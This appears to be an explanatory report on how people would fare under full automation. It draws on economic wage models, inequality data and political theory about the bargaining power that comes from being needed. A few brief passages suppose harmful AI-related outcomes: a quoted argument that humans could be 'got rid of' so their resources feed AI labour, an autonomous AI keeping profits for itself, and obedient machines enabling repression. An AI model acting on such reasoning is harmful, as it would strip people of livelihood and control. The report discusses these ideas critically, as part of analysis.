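# Would a world that no longer needs human labour be a utopia, a comfortable care home or a precarious position?

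## The question and the three answers

Full automation means that machines can do every economically valuable task at lower cost than a person. No country has reached it, but economists, engineers and philosophers have argued for about a century over how people would live in such a world, or in one close to it. Some expect a utopia, where everyone is rich and spends the day as they please. Others expect a kind of retirement, in which people live comfortably on what the machines produce but are in charge of very little. Still others expect a precarious position, in which people may live well, but only as long as whoever controls the machines keeps providing for them. All three groups can agree that the machines would produce a great deal, but they disagree about what else people would lose along with their jobs, and whether anything could make up for it.

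### What full automation would end

The word "can" in the definition matters because a law or a slow-moving firm may keep people in jobs that a machine would do more cheaply. The word "every" matters too, because if diners will pay extra for a human waiter, the waiter sells something that no machine sells, and automation is not yet complete in the strict sense.

Economically useful labour is human work that others would pay a living wage for, given what machines cost. The definition includes a living wage because nearly any work can be sold at some price. If a machine translates a page for a penny, a human translator can still find customers at a penny a page, but can't live on that income.

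Losing paid work is not the same as losing all activity. People would still bring up children, cook, garden and pray. They still play chess, decades after a computer beat the world champion. What disappears under full automation is other people's willingness to pay a living wage for any of it. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a more extreme condition, "post-instrumentality", in which human effort has lost its practical point as well.)

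Full automation would also differ in kind from today's unemployment. Much of the unemployment that governments fight comes from slumps, when customers stop buying and firms stop hiring, and the jobs return when demand recovers. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2014) recounts how the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished this from "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes thought technological unemployment was temporary, but under full automation it would last, because machines would do any new work too.

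Evidence about unemployed people today applies only partly to a fully automated world. They live among people who have jobs and expect them to look for one, and whose wages largely fund their benefits. Stella (2026) estimates that 68 cents of every US tax dollar comes from pay for work, in *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, a blog essay that draws on the American national accounts. A fully automated world would have no employed majority for people to feel inferior to, or to tax for their benefits.

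### Utopia: Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The best-known source of the hopeful answer is Keynes's short essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes wrote it during a slump, but looked beyond the slump to work out what a hundred years of compound growth would do. By his figures, capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He concluded that the standard of life in the leading economies would be between four and eight times higher by about 2030, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, he thought, humanity might then have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence. Major wars and a large rise in population did follow, but output per person in the United States in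 2024 was still 7.8 times its 1930 level, Stella reports, although working hours fell much less than Keynes expected.

Keynes offered the fifteen-hour week more as a remedy than as a forecast of leisure, though people usually quote it as a forecast. He believed that for ages to come everybody would need to do some work to be contented, so he proposed sharing the remaining work as widely as possible. Three-hour shifts might "put off the problem for a great while". The problem was what to do with freedom from necessity, a prospect he dreaded. He pointed to the wives of well-to-do men, who had lost their traditional tasks to wealth and could find nothing more amusing to do, and to the idle rich in general, most of whom he thought had "failed disastrously" at living without a job. He hoped that, with more experience, ordinary people would do better than the rich had.

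In the essay, Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. Growth can satisfy the absolute needs, but the relative ones may be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. Keynes expected morals to change and ease this problem somewhat, as the love of money lost its respectability, but he did not claim that abundance alone would end the desire for rank.

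Keynes also wrote little about ownership. He listed four things that would govern the speed of progress: control of population, the avoidance of war and civil strife, a willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate of saving. He did not include who owns the capital. He reckoned in averages, but a population can become eight times richer on average while most of the gain goes to a few people. Perhaps he had less reason to worry about this because he expected his grandchildren to work fifteen hours a week, which would still allow them to strike.

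### Retirement: Moravec and the pension from birth

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Age of Robots* (1993) that shorter hours could not be the final answer, because robots would displace people so broadly that the average workday would have to shrink to practically zero.

Moravec began with what would go wrong. People whom robots pushed out of farming and manufacturing would make their living by serving and amusing one another. But those services depend on customers who earn money in the primary industries, and robots do not buy services. Money would pile up in the industries, and in the extreme case the warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. The owners would still draw their profits, and Moravec compared them to feudal lords, with robots as their serfs. He did not think this would last, because a majority with free time, good communications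 and the vote would change the system.

Moravec had in mind using Social Security, the American state pension. Taxes on robot companies would top up the fund, and the government would lower the retirement age step by step "towards birth". In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told the interviewer, Blair, that workers whom automation had shut out of the job market would retire in descending age brackets, until the whole human race was living on industries that robots run. He saw "no alternative but retirement". He granted in 1993, and again in a shorter version of the argument, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), that the money could go out under another name, but he thought the word "pension" was "meaningful symbolism".

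He expected people to enjoy it. Hunter-gatherers in a good climate, he argued, had lived rather like the idle rich, and hard work was an emergency measure that had become a habit under civilisation. He thought existing retirement communities were "too sleepy" a model, since most of their residents have finished their life's work and are losing their health. He preferred the example of the citizens of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money paid for foreign workers to do the work that robots would do.

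The same body of work also includes less flattering descriptions of this future. *Robots* (1999), in The Futurist, reported in its notice of Moravec's 1998 book *Robot* that he thought machines might surpass people so far that people would have the standing of pets or of animals in a nature preserve. Moravec had written in 1993 that companies competing to please human customers would come to understand human psychology well enough to steer people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Charles Platt, who interviewed him for *Wired* in 1995, called the result a "retirement community of pampered humans". Elon University's database of predictions reproduces that passage, along with another in which Moravec agreed with Platt that the arrangement was unstable and said that everything would depend on how people made the machines and the corporate laws that controlled them. Bostrom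 also used the word "retirement" in a 2026 interview with *Wired*.

A retirement home and a care home are quite different institutions. Most people picture the resident of a retirement home as someone who has earned her rest by working for forty years and paying in. She has her own front door, comes and goes as she likes, and can move out if the place gets worse. The resident of a care home needs somebody to bring her meals, help her wash and give her the right tablets on time. How well she lives depends on how many staff there are, how patient they are and whether anyone inspects them. She may be just as comfortable as the woman in the retirement home when her care is good, but she can do far less about it when it is bad.

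Moravec's pension is meant to have the dignity of a retirement home, but it is not clear that it can, because a person who retires at birth has paid nothing in. Moravec himself noted that Social Security, which at first looked like a fund of saved wages, in practice moves money from current workers to current retirees. If robots replace the workers, the retirees' claim to that money rests only on law and votes. His comparisons of people to toddlers and pets are much closer to the care home.

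### Precariousness

Governments and firms now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and tolerably content, because they need people's work and the taxes on it. If machines take over the work, that reason disappears, and people who are no longer needed can suffer neglect even if nobody wishes them harm. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

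### Income, status and bargaining power

Jobs supply at least three things that full automation would take away: income, status and bargaining power. Status is a person's standing, in her own eyes and other people's, as someone who contributes. Workers have bargaining power because an employer or a government that needs their work has to take some account of what they want. Stella instead describes a wage as a price that directs labour to where it is worth most, a "ticket" to a share of what the economy makes, and a place in the world that gives structure to the day and contact with other people. That list covers income and much of status but leaves out power, which is what separates the second and third answers.

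Material provision means goods, services or money that people receive without working for them. It replaces income almost by definition, but whether it can replace either of the other two is an open question, so this report treats the three separately.

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive as pay for their work. If a café has £1,000 left at the end of the week after paying its suppliers, and gives £650 to its staff and £350 to its owner and landlord, its labour share is 65 per cent. The American economy is similar. Stella estimates that in 2023, 66 per cent of what Americans received for making the things households buy was pay for work, and 34 per cent went to owners. A falling labour share need not make anyone poor if people own enough of what earns the rest, but at present most do not. On the same estimates, the richest tenth of American households receives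 two-thirds of all income from ownership.

Status is harder to hand out. Part of it is a positional good, meaning its value depends on having more of it than others, so a government that pays everyone the same pension doesn't raise anyone's rank. But part of it is respect, which one person can have without taking it from another, and people may be able to find that in families, clubs, churches or sport.

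Two more terms help explain bargaining power, leverage and outside option. Leverage is the power to obtain concessions by withholding something the other side needs. A restaurant's only cook has leverage on a busy Friday evening because the restaurant can't serve dinner without them. An outside option is what each side would have without an agreement. A tenant negotiating her rent has a good outside option if she has already been offered another flat.

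The cook's case shows why the two should be kept separate, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose the restaurant makes £300 more an evening with her than without her, and she could earn £120 elsewhere. Any wage between £120 and £300 leaves both her and the owner better off than if she left, and they will bargain over the exact figure. Now suppose a machine can cook as well as she does for £30 an evening. The owner will not pay her more than £30, and since every other restaurant can have the machine too, she can no longer earn £120 elsewhere.

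Suppose next that the state pays every citizen £150 a day. The cook can refuse a bad job and still eat, so her outside option is better than it ever was. But she has not regained her leverage, because the owner can switch on the machine if she walks out. The state doesn't need her cooking or the tax on her wages either, so if it cuts the payment to £100, she can't put pressure on it by refusing to work. She would have to rely on her vote, the courts, whatever she owns, or the goodwill of the people in charge.

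### What would have to be true

Anyone who expects utopia must believe that something can make up for all three losses. What the machines produce must reach nearly everybody, which a high average does not guarantee. People must be able to find respect, and enough to do, without jobs. If those who stop working but keep their income do badly for years, Keynes's dread was better founded than his hope. And some arrangement must keep people provided for once they have no labour to withhold.

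The retirement answer requires somewhat less. Income has to continue, and status has to survive at least in the form that pensioners enjoy now. Moravec relied on the vote for bargaining power, calling it "one of the very few advantages humans retain". He saw no reason to give it to robots, and he expected the main job of voters to be protecting their retirement benefits. His version therefore depends on votes keeping their force once voters produce nothing. Those who think the care home is the truer picture don't need people to keep any status or power, but their view holds only if people who depend wholly on others are generally treated decently, even when money is tight or nobody is looking.

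The case for precariousness rests on two claims: that ordinary people are treated as well as they are partly because others need their work, and that votes, property and law cannot secure the same treatment once that need has gone. Both claims could be true even if the machines work well and people are happy without jobs. Both can also be checked against evidence. If governments that live on oil, and hardly need their citizens' work or taxes, treat those citizens as well as other governments do, that would cast serious doubt on the first claim. Pensioners are relevant to the second, because they have already stopped working and in many countries have kept their pensions for decades, though in countries where most other adults still work.

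## Economic models: what happens to wages and who receives the income

Of the three things a job supplies, economists have most to say about income. They model both how much an hour of human work would earn once a machine could do it and how much of the economy's output would go to people as pay, known as the labour share. Hourly pay can hold steady, or even rise, while the labour share shrinks almost to nothing.

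### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models this divergence clearly. Restrepo assumes that engineers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a known way to do every kind of economically valuable work, including physical work, with computers. This work uses computing power, or "compute", and some jobs may need so much that hiring a person is cheaper. He also assumes that the world's stock of compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing for ever.

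Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Growth depends on bottleneck work. If the amount of this work stays fixed while the economy expands, its price rises without limit. Likely examples, he says, include feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed without such a price rise. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps the work of academic economists as examples.

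Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people repaired power lines. As compute grew, machines would produce more of everything else, but the number of repairers would stay the same, so each repair would become more valuable. At some point a repair would be worth more than the compute a machine would need to do it, and firms would start using machines for repairs. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough for firms to do the same.

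This changes how people and computers combine. Before AGI, each is of little use without the other, so more computers make each worker more valuable. Afterwards their contributions simply add up. A worker who does a job that would take a machine ten units of compute contributes exactly as much as ten more units of compute would. Leaving aside the supplementary jobs that machines never take, Restrepo's equation for output becomes

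output = A × (compute + the compute-equivalent of all human work)

where A is the value of what one extra unit of compute can produce. A worker's compute-equivalent is the compute a machine would need for the most computationally demanding job she can do. In a competitive market, her wage settles at A times that amount. People in the supplementary jobs that machines leave alone earn less than this ceiling, because if the job paid more, firms would automate it.

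Compute keeps growing and the human contribution does not, so labour's share of income tends to zero, though this could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that all existing computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the world's computers are equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. But the long-run limit he cites is 10⁵⁴, and the combined brainpower of all humans is negligible compared with that.

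### An hour of work that a machine can copy

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and machines that can do every job. A machine needs 10 units of compute to do an hour of anyone's work, and each unit produces goods worth $2 wherever a firm uses it. No employer will pay a person more than $20 an hour, because a machine could do the same work with $20 of compute. Workers won't have to accept much less either. If a worker earns $15 an hour, she saves her employer $20 of compute, so a rival would offer her $16. The table shows what happens as the stock of compute grows.

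| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | All wages together | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $20 | $2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | $22,000 | $20 | $2,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | $2,002,000 | $20 | $2,000 | 0.1% |

A worker in the last row of the table can buy exactly as much as she could in the first, so if $20 an hour was a living wage before, it still is. But output per worker has risen from $40 an hour to about $20,000, and nearly all of the increase goes to whoever owns the compute.

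Wages could fall as AI gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page that collects the research group's findings, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an hour of machine work that costs $20 today would cost about 12 cents in two years, and employers would seem to have little reason to pay a person $20 for the same work.

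The economist Philip Trammell pointed out a flaw in this reasoning in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a day's valuable work, people will pay a lot for it. The same is true in Restrepo's model. Suppose that software becomes ten times more efficient at every job. Doing an hour of a worker's job now takes 1 unit of compute instead of 10, but each unit now makes $20 worth of goods instead of $2, so she still earns $20. Her wage drops to about $2 only if software improves tenfold at her job and hardly at all elsewhere, and even then she can change jobs if she knows another trade. Because most production still needs people, today's falling prices are a poor guide to wages in a world where it doesn't.

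Wages can still fall suddenly on the way to full automation. Restrepo finds that if compute is the main constraint, firms automate gradually and total wages keep rising. If software is the main constraint, firms automate each job as soon as somebody works out how. Workers in the last jobs to be automated may earn a large premium because no machine can yet do their work, then lose it suddenly when one can. Anton Korinek, in a talk called *The economics of transformative AI*, similarly thinks wages are likely to rise up to some threshold of automation and then suddenly collapse.

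### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Restrepo has a proof that, on his assumptions, workers as a group cannot lose. Take 1 per cent of the workforce and move them to a zone without AGI, where they produce things as people did before. They would make as much as they used to, and the rest of the economy would lose whatever they earn now. In a competitive economy no such reshuffle can raise total output, so their present earnings must be at least as high as their old ones. (The proof is about the sum of all wages, and some trades can still lose badly.)

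The proof assumes that people in this zone need nothing but their own labour. Real people would also need farmland, electricity and tools, and would have to compete with the AGI economy to buy them. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if land or energy is scarce, but argues that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". However, tenants with no savings own only their labour.

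In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett used this weak point to argue that wages could collapse. Before the Industrial Revolution, good land was scarce, so each extra farmer added less food than the one before, and wages sank to what would barely keep a worker alive. They could not stay below that level, because hungry workers died and the survivors' labour became more valuable. AGI would be like an enormous growth in the workforce, but the new workers would need energy rather than food, so competition could keep pushing pay down past the point at which people starve. Innovation might outpace this pressure for many years but not for ever, since productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. Barnett guessed that wages had about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within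 20 years, and two in three within 100. He was forecasting only wages, and noted that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

How soon a shortage of land would substantially lower wages depends on the share of income that goes to land. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, puts the share of world income that goes to natural resources at around 5 per cent. If that share stayed the same while workers (human and robot) and equipment both multiplied a thousandfold with no new technology, wages would fall by only about 29 per cent under the standard formula that Barnett uses. A millionfold increase would halve them. Trammell and Patel expect the share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, but that looks very distant, so a wage crash within 20 years would need some other cause.

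Barnett suggests that wages could fall because firms can copy AGI workers much faster than they can build railways and factories. In his formula, if labour's exponent is 0.6 and the amount of equipment stays the same, wages fall by 60 per cent when labour grows tenfold and by 84 per cent when it grows a hundredfold. The larger fall would take a $20 wage to about $3. Such growth in labour is plausible. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced agents at once. Barnett accepts, though, that AGI would also help to build the factories.

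Trammell describes another way wages could fall, even without a shortage of anything. Investors can fund tools for people or machines that work alone. As the machines become more productive, investors move money out of tools, leaving people with fewer and worse ones. In his equations, if capital takes a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, every fourfold rise in the productivity of the machines working alone halves wages. Better tools can offset this, and if they improve as fast as the machines, wages rise. This effect can't arise in Restrepo's model because his workers use no tools.

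The theory does not settle whether wages would rise or fall. Considering land alone, a fall in wages below subsistence seems far off. Whether wages would fall sharply in the first decade or two depends on how quickly AI labour grows compared with the equipment it needs, and on whether investors still find it worthwhile to provide equipment for human workers.

### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) made a well-known argument that people could keep good jobs however capable machines became. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties produce the most when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose an AI system can draft 60 contracts or design 20 gardens in an hour, and a woman can draft one contract or design one garden. The AI is far better at both, but it gives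 up three contracts for each garden it designs, while she gives up only one. They therefore produce more together if she designs gardens and the AI drafts contracts.

If an hour of a worker's labour saves a machine three minutes, her hourly pay can't exceed the value of those three minutes. She can earn at most $20 when machine time costs $400 an hour, and at most 20 cents when it costs $4. Comparative advantage guarantees that she can do something useful, but her pay depends on how scarce the machines are.

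Smith argued that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that physical limits on chips will soon make compute scarce. Gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart and a carbon atom is about 0.34 nanometres wide, from which it concludes that density can rise only 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and density depends on area, so shrinking everything 140-fold in both directions would raise density almost 20,000-fold. Firms can also make more chips.

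That last possibility is why the comparison with trade between countries fails. In David Ricardo's classic example, England traded cloth for Portuguese wine. England could not create another Portugal to trade with, but machine owners can build more machines. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods and its costs set the price of each. Human workers in his model therefore earn only the value of the compute they save.

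Worse, people and machines may need the same things. A gardener needs land for her food and her house. If the land and power that keep her alive could run machines that do fifty times her work, the machines' owners can outbid her, and her rent and groceries will cost more than she earns. A reader replying to Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* argued that if machines do the same work with fewer resources, it would make more sense to get rid of the humans and use what sustained them to produce more AI labour. Comparative advantage offers no protection here, because the theory assumes that both trading partners exist. Of Smith's two limits, a restriction on land and energy would help, but only if lawmakers pass it and keep it in force.

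### Work that customers want a person to do

People might also keep some jobs because customers value having a person do them. Audiences still pay to watch human chess players, and a dying patient may want company from someone who will also die. Voters might also want some jobs reserved for people on principle, such as sentencing someone to prison.

Restrepo accepts that people may prefer a human but thinks a large enough benefit would outweigh that preference. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from the best machine doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Human carers face the same wage ceiling as everyone else if enough compute can always make up for the missing person, but they face no ceiling if some customers would refuse the machine at any price.

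Even modest demand for services performed by people could support a lot of people. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year and has about 270 million adults. If it grew tenfold and Americans spent 5 per cent of their income on other people's labour, the labour share would be only 5 per cent, but those workers would share $15 trillion a year, or about $56,000 for every adult in the country.

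Still, it is doubtful that most people could live on such work. An average of $56,000 is a poor guide to typical pay in sport and music, where a few performers earn most of the money. Customers also seem to want a person far more for some services than for others. Few shoppers, for example, insist on a human cashier. Most customers would be people who own capital, so much of the work would be serving the rich. Jobs that the law reserves for people, such as judging court cases, are more secure, but there are few judges, and their pay comes from public funds, as a pension does. A minority would probably earn a living wage this way, and everyone else would need another source of income.

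### The arithmetic of provision

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would probably make wages collapse, but argue that most people would still be much better off. They work at Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring that future about as soon as possible. They call a tenfold increase in GDP a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if US tax revenues rose in proportion, the government could close Social Security's funding gap, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

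They do not show their working, but round figures for 2025 give a similar result. The federal government collected about $5 trillion and spent about $1.6 trillion of it on Social Security. Tenfold growth would raise revenue to $50 trillion, and the extra $45 trillion would come to about $167,000 for each of 270 million adults. Keeping the promise would therefore take nearly all of the new revenue. If Social Security's budget grew only tenfold, along with everything else, the payment would be about $59,000.

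The size of the payment depends heavily on growth. If the economy only doubled, the extra revenue would be about $18,500 per adult. Revenue would also have to keep pace with output, and since most of today's tax base is pay for work, the government would have to tax the owners of machines instead. The budget of every other federal programme, from defence to medical care, would have to stay roughly at its present level. A dollar would also have to buy about what it buys now. That is plausible for anything machines can make, but the price of a house near one's grandchildren would rise if every bidder had another $150,000 a year.

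A decent income for everyone would still be possible. Paying every American adult $40,000 a year would cost $10.8 trillion, which is 36 per cent of the economy's present output but 3.6 per cent of an output ten times as large. This would be harder for countries that own few of the machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) presents a model in which profits that go to foreign owners are as useless to a country's citizens as profits that an autonomous AI keeps for itself.

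### Who owns the machines

Barnett and colleagues also expect people's savings to help, because most families own something and a small stake might be enough to retire on in such a rich world. This may be true for families who own shares. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households held 54 per cent of the shares in public companies, the next 9 per cent held 39 per cent, and the poorer half held 1 per cent. If all the income of an economy ten times larger were distributed in those proportions, the poorer half would get $3 trillion, or about $22,000 per adult. But 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, so most of that half would probably get nothing. Many of them own part of a house instead, but an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots, so it may not bring them any of this income.

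As pay for work disappears, the distribution of income moves toward the distribution of capital, which is more unequal. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

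Inequality might keep growing. Until now, in their account, adding more machines per worker has lowered the return on each machine and raised wages, which has limited how far wealth concentrates. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit. The rich also save a larger share of their income and tend to earn better returns, partly because the fastest-growing companies are often private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. If two families start with the same fortune and reinvest all their returns, the one earning 8 per cent a year will have six and a half times as much after a century as the one earning 6 per cent.

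Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that the labour share would fall to zero. Unless machines replace people perfectly in everything, that would require capital to keep growing without limit, so new machines would always have to earn enough to be worth buying. Fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete, and investors need a high return just to cover the loss. Accumulation might therefore stop with capital taking 60 or 70 per cent of income. This is also a fair objection to Restrepo, who assumes that compute grows for ever. But a labour share of 30 per cent would be only about half of today's, and Albrecht's argument does not ensure that labour income would be spread evenly.

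Growiec and colleagues compared the remedies that economists have proposed. Labour income is fairly evenly spread because, as they put it, "everyone has exactly one brain", while people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. In their model, nearly all income ends up going to the owners of compute and robots, so the only policies that do much lasting good are giving everyone a share of the capital or taxing capital to fund a basic income. A basic income funded by taxes on wages would shrink as wages fell.

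Capital is harder to tax than workers because investors can move it abroad, whereas workers rarely emigrate over a tax rise. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal holdings in two countries. When one country raises its tax on capital, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At 100 per cent, which rapid automation might bring, this happens within a year. They think a lasting tax would need international agreement. Albrecht adds that as long as people still work, a tax on capital also hurts them, because it leaves them with less equipment. However, Trammell and Patel note that governments would no longer have to hold back from taxing high incomes to encourage hard work.

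The models give good grounds for thinking that a fully automated economy could afford to keep everyone in comfort, but they don't include a reason why anyone would choose to do so. Growiec and colleagues represent the payment to citizens as T, and the economist using their equations chooses its value. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of compute, but not who would bring either about. Barnett and colleagues expect welfare spending to keep growing with wealth, as it has for a century. For most of that century, however, governments also needed their citizens' work and the taxes on it.

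## Political theory: how being needed gives people power

Rulers who want wealth and an army have usually depended on their people to work, pay taxes and fight. If rulers treat them badly enough, people may do these things grudgingly or not at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that much of what people value in modern states grew out of this dependence, and that even dictators have to take it into account.

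### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Workers can strike. Even if they never do, a country needs people who can read and count to compete in industry, so its government has a selfish reason to build schools. Taxpayers can refuse to pay or hide what they earn. Governments collect most of their revenue without sending collectors, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Levi on how heavily states rely on this voluntary compliance. Without it, a government would have to spend much of its revenue on collecting taxes.

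Soldiers' bargaining power depends partly on their weapons. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an example from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so the battlefield was dominated by the small elite in chariots who could carry bronze weapons. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population. As massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell.

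Rulers also need soldiers and police to keep order at home, and officers from the local population may refuse to fire on it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that dictators today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. Machines that obeyed every order would remove that limit.

Full automation would end people's role as workers. It would also end most of their role as taxpayers, because tax revenue would come from whoever owns the machines. Governments would still need human soldiers and police unless they let machines do that work too.

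### What each side could do alone

The restaurant cook in the first section lost her leverage when a machine learned to cook, and similar arithmetic applies to a whole country. Suppose the people who own the country's land and factories can work with the other citizens to produce 100 a year. If the two sides can't agree on terms, each can make 10 alone, so cooperation creates a surplus of 80. If they split the surplus equally, each side gets 40 on top of its own 10, for a total of 50.

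Now the owners buy machines. They can produce 1,000 with the citizens' help and 985 without it. The citizens can still make 10 alone, so cooperation adds only 5 (1,000 − 985 − 10). The citizens get their 10 plus half of the 5, which is 12.5, and the owners get 987.5. The country has become ten times richer, but its citizens have lost three-quarters of their income. Even if they won all 5, they would have only 15. Anything above that must come from votes, law, force or goodwill.

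Productive machines alone would not do this. If the owners could make only 500 without the citizens' help, the surplus would be 490 and the citizens would get 255, five times what they had before. The citizens' income depends on how much the owners would lose without them, and full automation reduces that loss to almost nothing.

The example treats millions of citizens as a single bargainer. In practice, one worker who walks out seldom does an employer much harm, so people have to act together. OpenAI's staff did so in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The company could do little without its staff, which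 gave them leverage, and they had an excellent outside option because Microsoft had already promised to hire anyone who came. Altman was back within days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board.

The staff had powerful allies in investors, who were exploring legal action, and Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing hardware. Their threat could still have failed. According to the staff's letter, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described, the board had replied that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. People have no leverage over someone who is willing to lose what they withhold. The letter also wouldn't have worked if OpenAI's models had been able to do its researchers' jobs, since the board could then have accepted 747 resignations and carried on.

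### Revolt and the vote

Strikes and resignations can win a concession, but the other side may take it back when the pressure eases. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) used this problem to explain why the rich minority that controlled most Western states in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poorer people who could be expected to use it to tax the rich.

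In their model, the poor are a majority and can sometimes overthrow the government, for instance when it is weak or they are well organised. A revolution gives them the country's wealth but destroys part of it. Suppose the poor have 40 a year under the rich, would have 60 after a revolution, and would vote themselves 70 in a democracy. When the poor can revolt, the rich can try to calm them by paying them 70 that year, but nothing makes the rich keep paying once the danger has passed.

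If the poor can revolt in only one year out of ten, they can expect 70 in those years and 40 in the rest, an average of 43. They would do better to revolt while they can. The rich can prevent this only by giving them the vote, because voters can also set taxes in years when a revolt isn't possible. If the poor can revolt in nine years out of ten, they can expect an average of 67. This is more than they would get from a revolution, so the rich can buy peace without sharing power.

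The model therefore implies that poor people are less likely to get the vote if they are always dangerous than if they are dangerous only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Its rulers set up a welfare state while keeping real power away from parliament. Britain and France, which had weaker workers' movements, extended the vote.

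Their main evidence is that reform tended to follow unrest. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced an electoral reform in 1831, after two decades of riots, he said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Crowds rioted in Hyde Park in 1866, and the next year Parliament passed an act that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Sweden's conservatives accepted reform in November 1918, when they feared that workers' protests would turn into revolution. The new voters seem to have gained a good deal. In Britain, school enrolment among ten-year-olds rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent by 1900.

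Another possible explanation is that Enlightenment ideas persuaded the rich that excluding most people from the vote was unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so they don't explain why Sweden and Germany took so much longer than Britain to extend the vote. Unrest doesn't fully explain the timing either. The Chartists, a mass movement of British workers, petitioned for the vote three times between 1839 and 1848, and Parliament refused each time. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes to women had changed, since the suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution.

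In this model, the rich make concessions because the poor can revolt, whether or not anyone needs their labour. Full automation could therefore weaken or strengthen the threat of revolt. If machines did the policing and soldiering for the rich, no revolt could succeed, and the rich in the model would never redistribute money or extend the vote. But a successful revolution would gain far more, because automated factories could keep running under new owners. Control of the police and military machines might then matter more than control of the factories.

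The model also assumes that the rich can't take back the vote once they have given it, so it is more useful for understanding how people might gain the vote than for judging whether they would keep it.

### Could democracy outlast the value of labour?

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel asked whether democracy will last. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Two-century trends often reverse. Some ancient Greek cities had something close to democracy for a couple of hundred years and then lost it.

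Garfinkel builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's wider work to argue that democracy spread when it did because industrialisation left the rich with less to lose from democracy and made repression riskier for them. Before industry, the rich mostly owned land, which a new government could easily divide among the peasants. A car factory is harder to divide without wrecking it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefit from educated workers, so they object less to paying for schools. They have more to fear from refusing reform, because workers live close together in cities, armies need conscripts, and unrest at one point in a supply chain can stop production at many others.

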